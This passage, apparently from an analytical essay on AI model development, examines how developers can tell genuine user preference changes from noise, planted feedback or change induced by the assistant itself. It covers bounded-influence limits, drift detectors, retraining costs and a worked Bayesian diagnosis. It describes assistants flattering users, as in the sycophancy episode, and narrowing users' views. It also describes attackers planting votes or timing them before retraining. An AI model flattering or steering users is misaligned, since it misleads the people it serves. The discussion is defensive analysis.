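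This check can miss adaptation that has lasted a lifetime. Nussbaum reports the economist Amartya Sen's example of a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, a year after a famine. Widows tended to be especially deprived, yet only 2.5% of them described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 45.6% of widowers. People who have never had good health care, or good answers from an assistant, may not ask for them as soon as they become available.

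Nussbaum also argues that Elster's test rejects too many preferences. A short adult who gives up a childhood dream of playing professional basketball has adapted to a limit, and is probably better off for it. A woman who accepts lower pay for heavier work has adapted too. To explain why only the second case is troubling, we need a view about what people have a right to expect, which we can't get from looking at the process alone.

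According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader opposes accounts like Nussbaum's that, in her view, portray women as victims of their cultures. She thinks oppressed people often make reasonable choices among bad options. Similarly, someone who chooses short answers because of a slow internet connection has nothing wrong with their taste. The developer should keep sending short answers while working to make long ones load faster.

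### When the endorsement is itself induced

Bob the believer endorses his own conversion. Asking him to reflect on it won't help if the conversion also changed what he accepts as evidence. The developer could ask whether he endorses his way of reflecting, but the same influence may have shaped that answer, and his answer to each further question. This is the regress objection to any test that relies on endorsement. In the experiment on moral judgments, for example, chatbots made some people stricter and others more lenient. If both groups endorsed their new views, we couldn't tell from their endorsement which chatbot, if either, had misled them.

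Asking the earlier self doesn't stop the regress, since upbringing, advertising and hardship shaped that self as well.

The best reply is that outside influence can't be enough to disqualify a judgment, because then no judgment would count, including the judgment that Bob's conversion was bad. A developer can instead ask whether the endorsement depends on the particular influence under suspicion. The developer can test this by changing that influence and leaving the rest of the person's life alone. For example, the developer can tell users exactly how the change came about, give them the opposing arguments from a source outside the assistant's control, or ask them again after a few weeks without the assistant. Approval that rests on flattery or a false belief should often weaken under these conditions, whereas a student who has learned statistics can find out everything about the tutor's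 methods and still be glad of the lessons.

These checks provide evidence but can fail. Bob may decide that the explanation is part of the conspiracy, and a habit can outlast a few weeks' break. The developer also has to choose which influences to suspect and what counts as a fair opportunity to reflect. Nussbaum argues that any procedure we could accept for choosing political principles already contains values, such as the idea that people should deliberate as equals and without fear. If the same is true here, the regress ends in a value judgment that the developer has to make and defend, however much data there is about Bob.

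### Limits on the amount of influence

If people can't agree on which changes are legitimate, a developer could limit how far the system changes anyone at all. *Constructive Alignment* proposes this under the name "bounded influence". Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between people's expected preference state with the system and under a chosen baseline. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

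B is a budget for the total. The paper presents δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but it caps Δ(t), which is the size of the gap at time t. With a cap of 3 points, an assistant could move someone's preferences by 3 points overnight, but not by 1 point a month for four months. To limit the speed, the developer would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

A different problem with the budget is that it counts a lasting change again at every step. This makes sense for manipulation, which does more harm the longer it lasts. For education it is backwards, because a lesson that students remember uses up more of the budget than one they soon forget.

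The formula also compares expected states, so if a developer applies it to a whole population, an assistant that pushes half its users one way and half the other could show no gap.

The choice of baseline matters most. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education. Suppose the budget is 20 points and an AI tutor moves a student's preferences by 2 points a month for six months, as the student learns the subject and comes to want shorter, more technical answers.

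| Baseline | Gap in each month | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 42 | Blocked |
| Human tutor who teaches half as fast | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 21 | Blocked |
| Human tutor who teaches equally fast | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Allowed |

If the baseline is no teaching, the limit blocks the learning the student came for. If the baseline is the slower human tutor, the limit blocks the AI tutor because it teaches better. A human baseline can also allow too much, because an AI propagandist no more effective than a human one has a gap of zero, so the limit doesn't block it.

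*Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve serious harm, such as addiction or discrimination. The programme in Andhra Pradesh could have exceeded a limit based on that baseline, since it greatly changed what the women were willing to accept.

The paper combines the limit with four other constraints. The system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values. At the end, the person should endorse the whole course of events. Factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences shouldn't be expected to grow. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

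The constraint on factual errors is probably the most useful addition, because it separates some cases that a limit on size can't. It would count against showing Bob conspiracy theories but not against a good statistics course. However, it deliberately leaves out moral disagreement, so a chatbot that said nothing false could make someone's moral judgments harsher without violating it. The constraint on endorsement has the same weakness as the final rule, since the person who endorses the outcome may be the product of the influence.

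A limit on influence would therefore work better as a trigger for review than as a ban. When the gap passes the limit, the developer would examine how the change happened and whether users still endorse it once they know how it happened. *Constructive Alignment* also argues that requirements should be stricter for systems that stay with people for a long time, adapt to them individually or influence them strongly. The limit could also vary by subject, since a language tutor needs plenty of room to change what its students want to read but almost none to change how they vote.

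## What false detections cost and how to respond under uncertainty

Even a developer who knows which kinds of preference change to follow rarely knows for certain which kind has occurred. Waiting for more evidence is also a choice, because users keep getting the current assistant in the meantime. How much harm a mistake does depends on both the true cause of the change and the developer's response.

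| True cause | Follow the change | Wait | Discard the new feedback | Investigate the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Good evidence lost, behaviour unstable | Right response | Some honest votes lost | Staff time wasted |
| Genuine change | Right, unless there is a separate reason not to | Outdated answers | Sincere people lose their say | Outdated answers and wasted staff time |
| Feedback manipulation | Attackers get what they want | Attack continues, but the assistant stays as it was | Right response | Staff look in the wrong place |
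| System-induced change | The assistant reinforces its own influence | The influence continues | Evidence of the influence lost | Right response |

### What each mistake does

A developer who treats noise as a new preference throws away good data. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 comparisons in which 70% of users chose the detailed answer. Chance typically moves that figure by about half a point. If a false alarm leads the developer to keep only the latest 100 comparisons, chance typically moves the new figure by almost five points. The assistant's style may change as a result, and users then have to adjust to a change they didn't ask for.

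Missing a real change leaves the assistant out of date, and the harm grows as more people's preferences change. Complaints may also stop, because people who find the answers useless can leave.

If the developer mistakes a sincere change for manipulation, people lose their influence without knowing it. Social media researchers have a lot of experience with this error. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) describes how Botometer, a popular tool for spotting automated accounts, classified the verified accounts of Reuters, Bernie Sanders and the US president as bots. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) notes that newer methods, which look for coordinated groups, can mistake highly coordinated humans for automated accounts. Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens because, as *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social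 Media* (2023) points out, nobody outside the group knows whether two users acted alike by agreement or because they think alike.

Even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest users than manipulators. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are manipulators, and the detector flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It flags 45 manipulators and 95 honest users. If the system discards their votes, about two thirds of the discarded votes are sincere.

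A developer can also accept that people are sincere and still overrule them because it thinks the old behaviour is better for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist users' stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing, but it leaves both questions open. A developer who calls the new votes fake avoids these questions, which is a reason to demand good evidence that the votes are fake.

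Following a change that the assistant produced can entrench it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model an AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person has some private evidence. The AI pools everyone's opinions, and each person treats its answer as an independent source, although it already includes their own opinion. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report a more confident opinion to the AI, and the cycle repeats. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

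number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving the other's opinion the same weight as one's own. If 100 people each give the AI's opinion half weight, the AI has to discount each person's opinion to a fiftieth or less to avoid this. A preference for long answers has no true value to miss, but a developer can double-count it in the same way, by treating votes that the assistant influenced as fresh evidence of what people want.

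Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT models. The trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of three model updates. This is early evidence, and when they followed heavy users individually, all six measures of variety pointed down after updates but only two results were statistically significant. But over the whole period, variety rose among people using the cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

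### How attackers can use automatic resets

Some systems respond to every alarm by discarding the old data, retraining and treating the new level as normal. In the earlier attack, 273 planted votes added to 1,000 honest ones lowered the detailed answer's share to 55%. If the developer keeps the 10,000 earlier comparisons, the share across all the data is 68.3%. If the system discards them, the share is 55%, because most of the evidence against the attackers is gone. The detector's baseline also becomes 55%, so the attackers can start their next push from there.

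Resets also use resources. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that unnecessary adaptation takes computing time and could paralyse a system while it recovers. Planted examples that look new can also use up the limited budget for expert labels, since the developer pays for each check even if the expert recognises the example as false. An attacker who wanted to keep the assistant out of date could set off false alarms until the developer had too few resources left to respond to a real change.

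### When retraining pays

A genuine change doesn't always justify retraining. A new version costs computing power and staff time, and it may be worse in ways that nobody tested. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare the cost of one retraining with the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. They call this ratio α. They also let L be the most that training on one more period's data can change the error rate. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

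T − √(α / L)

Suppose α is 0.9 and another month of data changes the error rate by at most half a percentage point, so L is 0.005. The square root of α/L is then 13.4 months, so retraining can't be worthwhile within a year.

Drift detectors don't use α, which is higher when retraining is more expensive. Regol and colleagues calculated the best retraining schedule in hindsight for data on Australian electricity prices. It had no retrainings when α was 0.9 and an average of 5.6 when α was 0.1. A detector based on ADWIN, the method with a self-adjusting window, triggered an average of one retraining in both cases, which was too many at 0.9 and too few at 0.1. Regol and colleagues' own method, which forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible new ones, retrained 0.1 times when α was 0.9 and 2.5 times when it was 0.1.

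Whether retraining is worthwhile also depends on what people ask for. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that a detector may indicate that retraining is needed even if the outdated part of the model affects few current queries. If users' taste in poems has changed but almost nobody asks for poems, the developer can wait. The old model can become a problem later, when people start asking for poems, even if their taste changed long before.

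*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each model could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model took time to train and deploy. The table gives average accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
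| Retrain when recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain after an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best on sudden and gradual drift because the other policies used their retraining budgets badly. When new models deployed quickly, the error threshold reacted to noise and used up its budget before the sudden drift arrived. Slow deployment raised the threshold's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% because it couldn't start another retraining while one was in progress, which left some of the budget for the real change. ADWIN had the opposite problem and often missed gradual drift. The error threshold led on recurring drift, but not by a statistically significant margin.

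When the model also learned a little from every new example, all the policies, including never retraining, finished within about 1.3 points of one another on each dataset. Dasari recommends such continuous learning where it is possible. But the models were simple linear classifiers, correct labels arrived immediately, and every drift was real. An assistant that learns from every vote as it arrives also learns from planted votes. A fixed retraining schedule doesn't fully prevent this either, because attackers who know the schedule can vote just before each retraining.

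Alarms did better in a simulation in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026). The developer paid for each retraining but could retrain any number of times, so a false alarm didn't use up a retraining that a later change would need. Katz also tuned every policy on practice data. The study defines cost as the price of retraining plus the loss from worse predictions. Over 200 periods in which nothing shifted, retraining every period cost 21.06, the best fixed schedule 2.77, never retraining 0.88, and CUSUM, which adds up evidence of change, 0.55. CUSUM beat never retraining because the models started with only 300 observations, so an occasional update with more data helped.

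When shifts did occur, Katz's method cost about a third less than the best fixed schedule, and CUSUM did nearly as well. Katz's method compares the model in use with a copy that keeps learning, and accounts for the two drifting apart even when nothing has changed. The two studies suggest that alarms are worth acting on if the developer can tune them to the cost of retraining and can tolerate some false ones. A schedule is safer when only a few retrainings are available.

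### A thousand topics and ten false alarms a day

A company that monitors one topic can investigate every alarm. Suppose it monitors 1,000 topics, makes 100 comparisons a day on each, and uses detectors that average one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons. On average, each topic has a false alarm only once every 100 days, but the company gets 10 a day across all topics.

Suppose a system tracks 1,000 topics and its detectors raise 10 false alarms a day. If each topic really changes once in 1,000 days, there is on average one real change a day. Even if the detectors catch every real change, 10 of every 11 alarms are false.

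With a stricter threshold of one false alarm per million comparisons, the company gets one every ten days, though real changes take longer to detect.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show why a long average wait between false alarms isn't enough. If nothing has changed and a developer stops monitoring at the first alarm and reports the result, every reported change is false, whether the alarm took a day or ten years. They therefore limit the expected share of reported changes that are false to α times the expected monitoring time. With α at 0.0001 per time step and an expected 1,000 steps of monitoring, the limit is 10%. This α is unrelated to the cost of retraining.

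One of their procedures runs an e-detector, the gambling-style measure of evidence, on each topic. It reports a group of topics if each one's evidence reaches

number of topics / (α × number of topics in the group)

With 1,000 topics, a change in a single topic needs an evidence value of 10 million to raise an alarm, but if ten topics change together, each needs only 1 million. This suits an assistant, since a new taste for brevity would probably show up in many topics at once. A bad update or a broad attack would too, so a group alarm is stronger evidence that something changed but doesn't make the cause any clearer.

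### A worked diagnosis

After an alarm, the developer can assign a probability to each possible cause and revise it as evidence arrives. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the cause, meaning that once the cause is known, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other.

Suppose the share of people choosing the detailed answer has fallen and CUSUM has raised an alarm. Based on past alarms, the developer thinks noise is the most likely cause. They ask the same people to judge the same saved answers again, and the change persists. They then check the holdout group, which still has the old version, and find no change there.

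| | Noise | Genuine change | Manipulation | System-induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the alarm | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the change would persist on re-asking | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Probability after re-asking | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Chance that it would be absent in the holdout group | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability after the holdout comparison | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

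Each update uses Bayes' rule. For genuine change, the developer multiplies 0.25 by 0.80 to get 0.20. The products for all four causes are 0.05, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.14, which add up to 0.41, so the new probability of genuine change is 0.20/0.41, or 0.49. The second update works the same way, starting from the new probabilities.

Re-asking makes genuine change the most likely explanation, because noise seldom lasts. It does little to distinguish genuine from system-induced change, since both usually last. Comparison with the holdout group distinguishes them well, because a change with outside causes should appear in that group too. Not finding the change there also doubles the probability of noise, from 0.12 to 0.24, because a chance result in one group needn't appear in the other.

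That increase shows where the independence assumption is weak. Noise that persists after re-asking probably comes from something longer-lasting than a careless click, such as a busy season, which would also affect the holdout group. If the chance that such noise is absent from the holdout group is 0.20 instead of 0.90, the final probability of noise is only 0.07, and that of system-induced change is 0.74. The probability of genuine change rises slightly to 0.13, so the case for following the votes remains weak.

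The starting probabilities matter more when the company monitors many topics. In the example with 10 false alarms for every real one, the probability of noise starts at 0.91 instead of 0.50. If the other causes stay equally likely relative to one another, the probability of noise is still 0.58 after the change persists on re-asking, and the probability of genuine change rises to only 0.23.

### How sure to be before following a change

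Let p be the probability of genuine change. Let C_false be the cost of following a change that isn't genuine, and C_missed the cost of failing to follow one that is. Following has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not following has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Following is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Katz gives the same formula for retraining, where the costs are those of an unnecessary update and of keeping a stale model.

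If a wrong update is three times as bad as a missed change, the developer follows the votes only if the probability that the change is genuine is above 0.75. That probability is 0.49 after re-asking and 0.11 after the holdout comparison, so the developer doesn't update at either point. If a missed change is three times as bad as a wrong update, the threshold is 0.25. The developer would then update as soon as the change persisted on re-asking, and the holdout comparison would later show that this was probably a mistake.

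Updating was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the developer could have considered waiting for more. If a wrong update costs 1 and missing a genuine change costs 3, following the votes straight after re-asking has an expected cost of 0.51. There is a 46% chance that the change will be absent in the holdout group, in which case the developer leaves the assistant alone, at an expected cost of 0.32. Otherwise the probability of genuine change rises to 0.81, and following it has an expected cost of 0.19. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.25, which is 0.26 less than the expected cost of updating without the holdout result. If a wrong update costs $100,000, the developer should be willing to pay up to $26,000 for that result, including the cost of outdated answers during the wait.

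With losses of 3 and 1, the comparison reduces the expected loss by about 0.12. With losses of 9 and 1, it doesn't reduce it at all, because even the most favourable result gives a probability of only 0.81, below the threshold of 0.90. The developer might still want the comparison to help decide whether to investigate the system, a use the formula doesn't cover.

A single C_false is also a simplification, since following an attack or a system-induced change can do more harm than following noise. Suppose a missed change does 3 units of harm, following a system-induced change does 5, and any other wrong update does 1. After re-asking, the expected harm is 1.88 from following and 1.46 from not following, so the developer should wait after all. Katz adds that the formula covers only one step ahead, and that a full treatment, which includes the value of deciding later, can move the threshold.

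How much harm each kind of error does is partly a value judgment. A company that earns more when people use its assistant for longer may underestimate the harm of adapting to a preference change that increases use. It would be better to decide how to weigh these harms before an alarm, when nobody knows which decision the weights will favour.

### What to do after an alarm

Factories and laboratories have long faced a similar problem. In its handbook, NIST, the US standards agency, advises laboratories to repeat a measurement after a warning signal to check whether chance, a glitch or a permanent change caused it. Possible faults include recording errors and an inexperienced operator. If the laboratory can't bring the process back under control, NIST advises setting new limits from recent data. A developer can likewise leave the detector's baseline unchanged until the cause is reasonably clear,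 and store the disputed votes without training on them.

The checks can then run from cheap to expensive:

1. **Check the measurement and the respondents.** Look for a broken button, a new form, changed instructions or missing data, and compare the mix of voters with the earlier mix. A fault that arrived with an update would persist on re-asking and be absent in the holdout group, so the worked diagnosis would wrongly blame the assistant's influence.
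2. **Check the sources.** See whether the change comes from new accounts, a few very active users or votes within a short period, and whether a panel of verified people shows it too. Coordination alone doesn't make a vote false.
3. **Repeat the question.** Show the same people the same saved answers after any temporary cause should have passed.
4. **Compare with the holdout group.** This works only if the developer set the group aside before the change.
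5. **Ask the people concerned.** Find out why they now choose differently, and whether they still would if they knew how the change came about.
6. **Make small, reversible updates.** Give the new behaviour to a random few per cent of users, decide in advance what would end the trial, and judge it on more than thumbs-up ratings.

The developer can stop early if a check settles the matter. If the assistant may be hurting people, the developer should withdraw the suspect version before looking for the cause. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery quickly, then on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

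Asking people what they prefer can change the preferences the developer is trying to measure. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference had been weak. Someone who picks the short answer on a whim may therefore pick it again because they picked it before, making the change seem to persist. Asking a random half of the group only at the later date would help reveal this effect.

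Reversible trials reduce the harm from a wrong update, so the developer needs less certainty to start a trial. If limiting an update to a few users and making it easy to undo reduces C_false from 3 to 0.5, with C_missed still at 1, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.33. The developer could then run the trial after asking users again. But restoring the old model may not restore users' old preferences, so a trial of anything that might shape those preferences should be small and brief. OpenAI concluded from its own experience that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

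### Mixed causes and other failures

The diagnosis assumes a single cause, but an assistant might be responsible for 10 points of a fall and outside events for another 5. A probability of 0.60 for system-induced change doesn't mean that the assistant caused 60% of the fall. In a mixed case, the developer should estimate the size of each contribution, then perhaps adapt to the 5 points caused by outside events while investigating the 10 attributed to the assistant.

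Sometimes the contributions to a preference change can't be separated even in principle. Suppose an advertising campaign against long answers persuades only people who are already tired of the assistant's long answers. Removing either the campaign or the assistant's long answers would have prevented the whole fall in their preference for long answers, so any division of the fall between the two causes would be arbitrary.

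One person's preferences can also move in different directions. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A student may want a quick answer tonight and still want to understand the subject by the exam. The votes record the first wish, and a developer who follows them may work against the second. This is one reason to ask what the quick answer is for before deciding that the student's preference has changed.

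The calculation also can't show that the true cause is missing from the list. Because the probabilities of the listed causes always add up to 1, leaving out the true cause makes one of the others look more likely than it is. Including "something else" with a modest probability helps, as does treating evidence that fits none of the listed causes as a reason to look again.

Repeating the question and running a trial both take time, so the whole sequence may take months, and preferences may change again before it ends. In the meantime, the developer can offer a personal setting for something like answer length.
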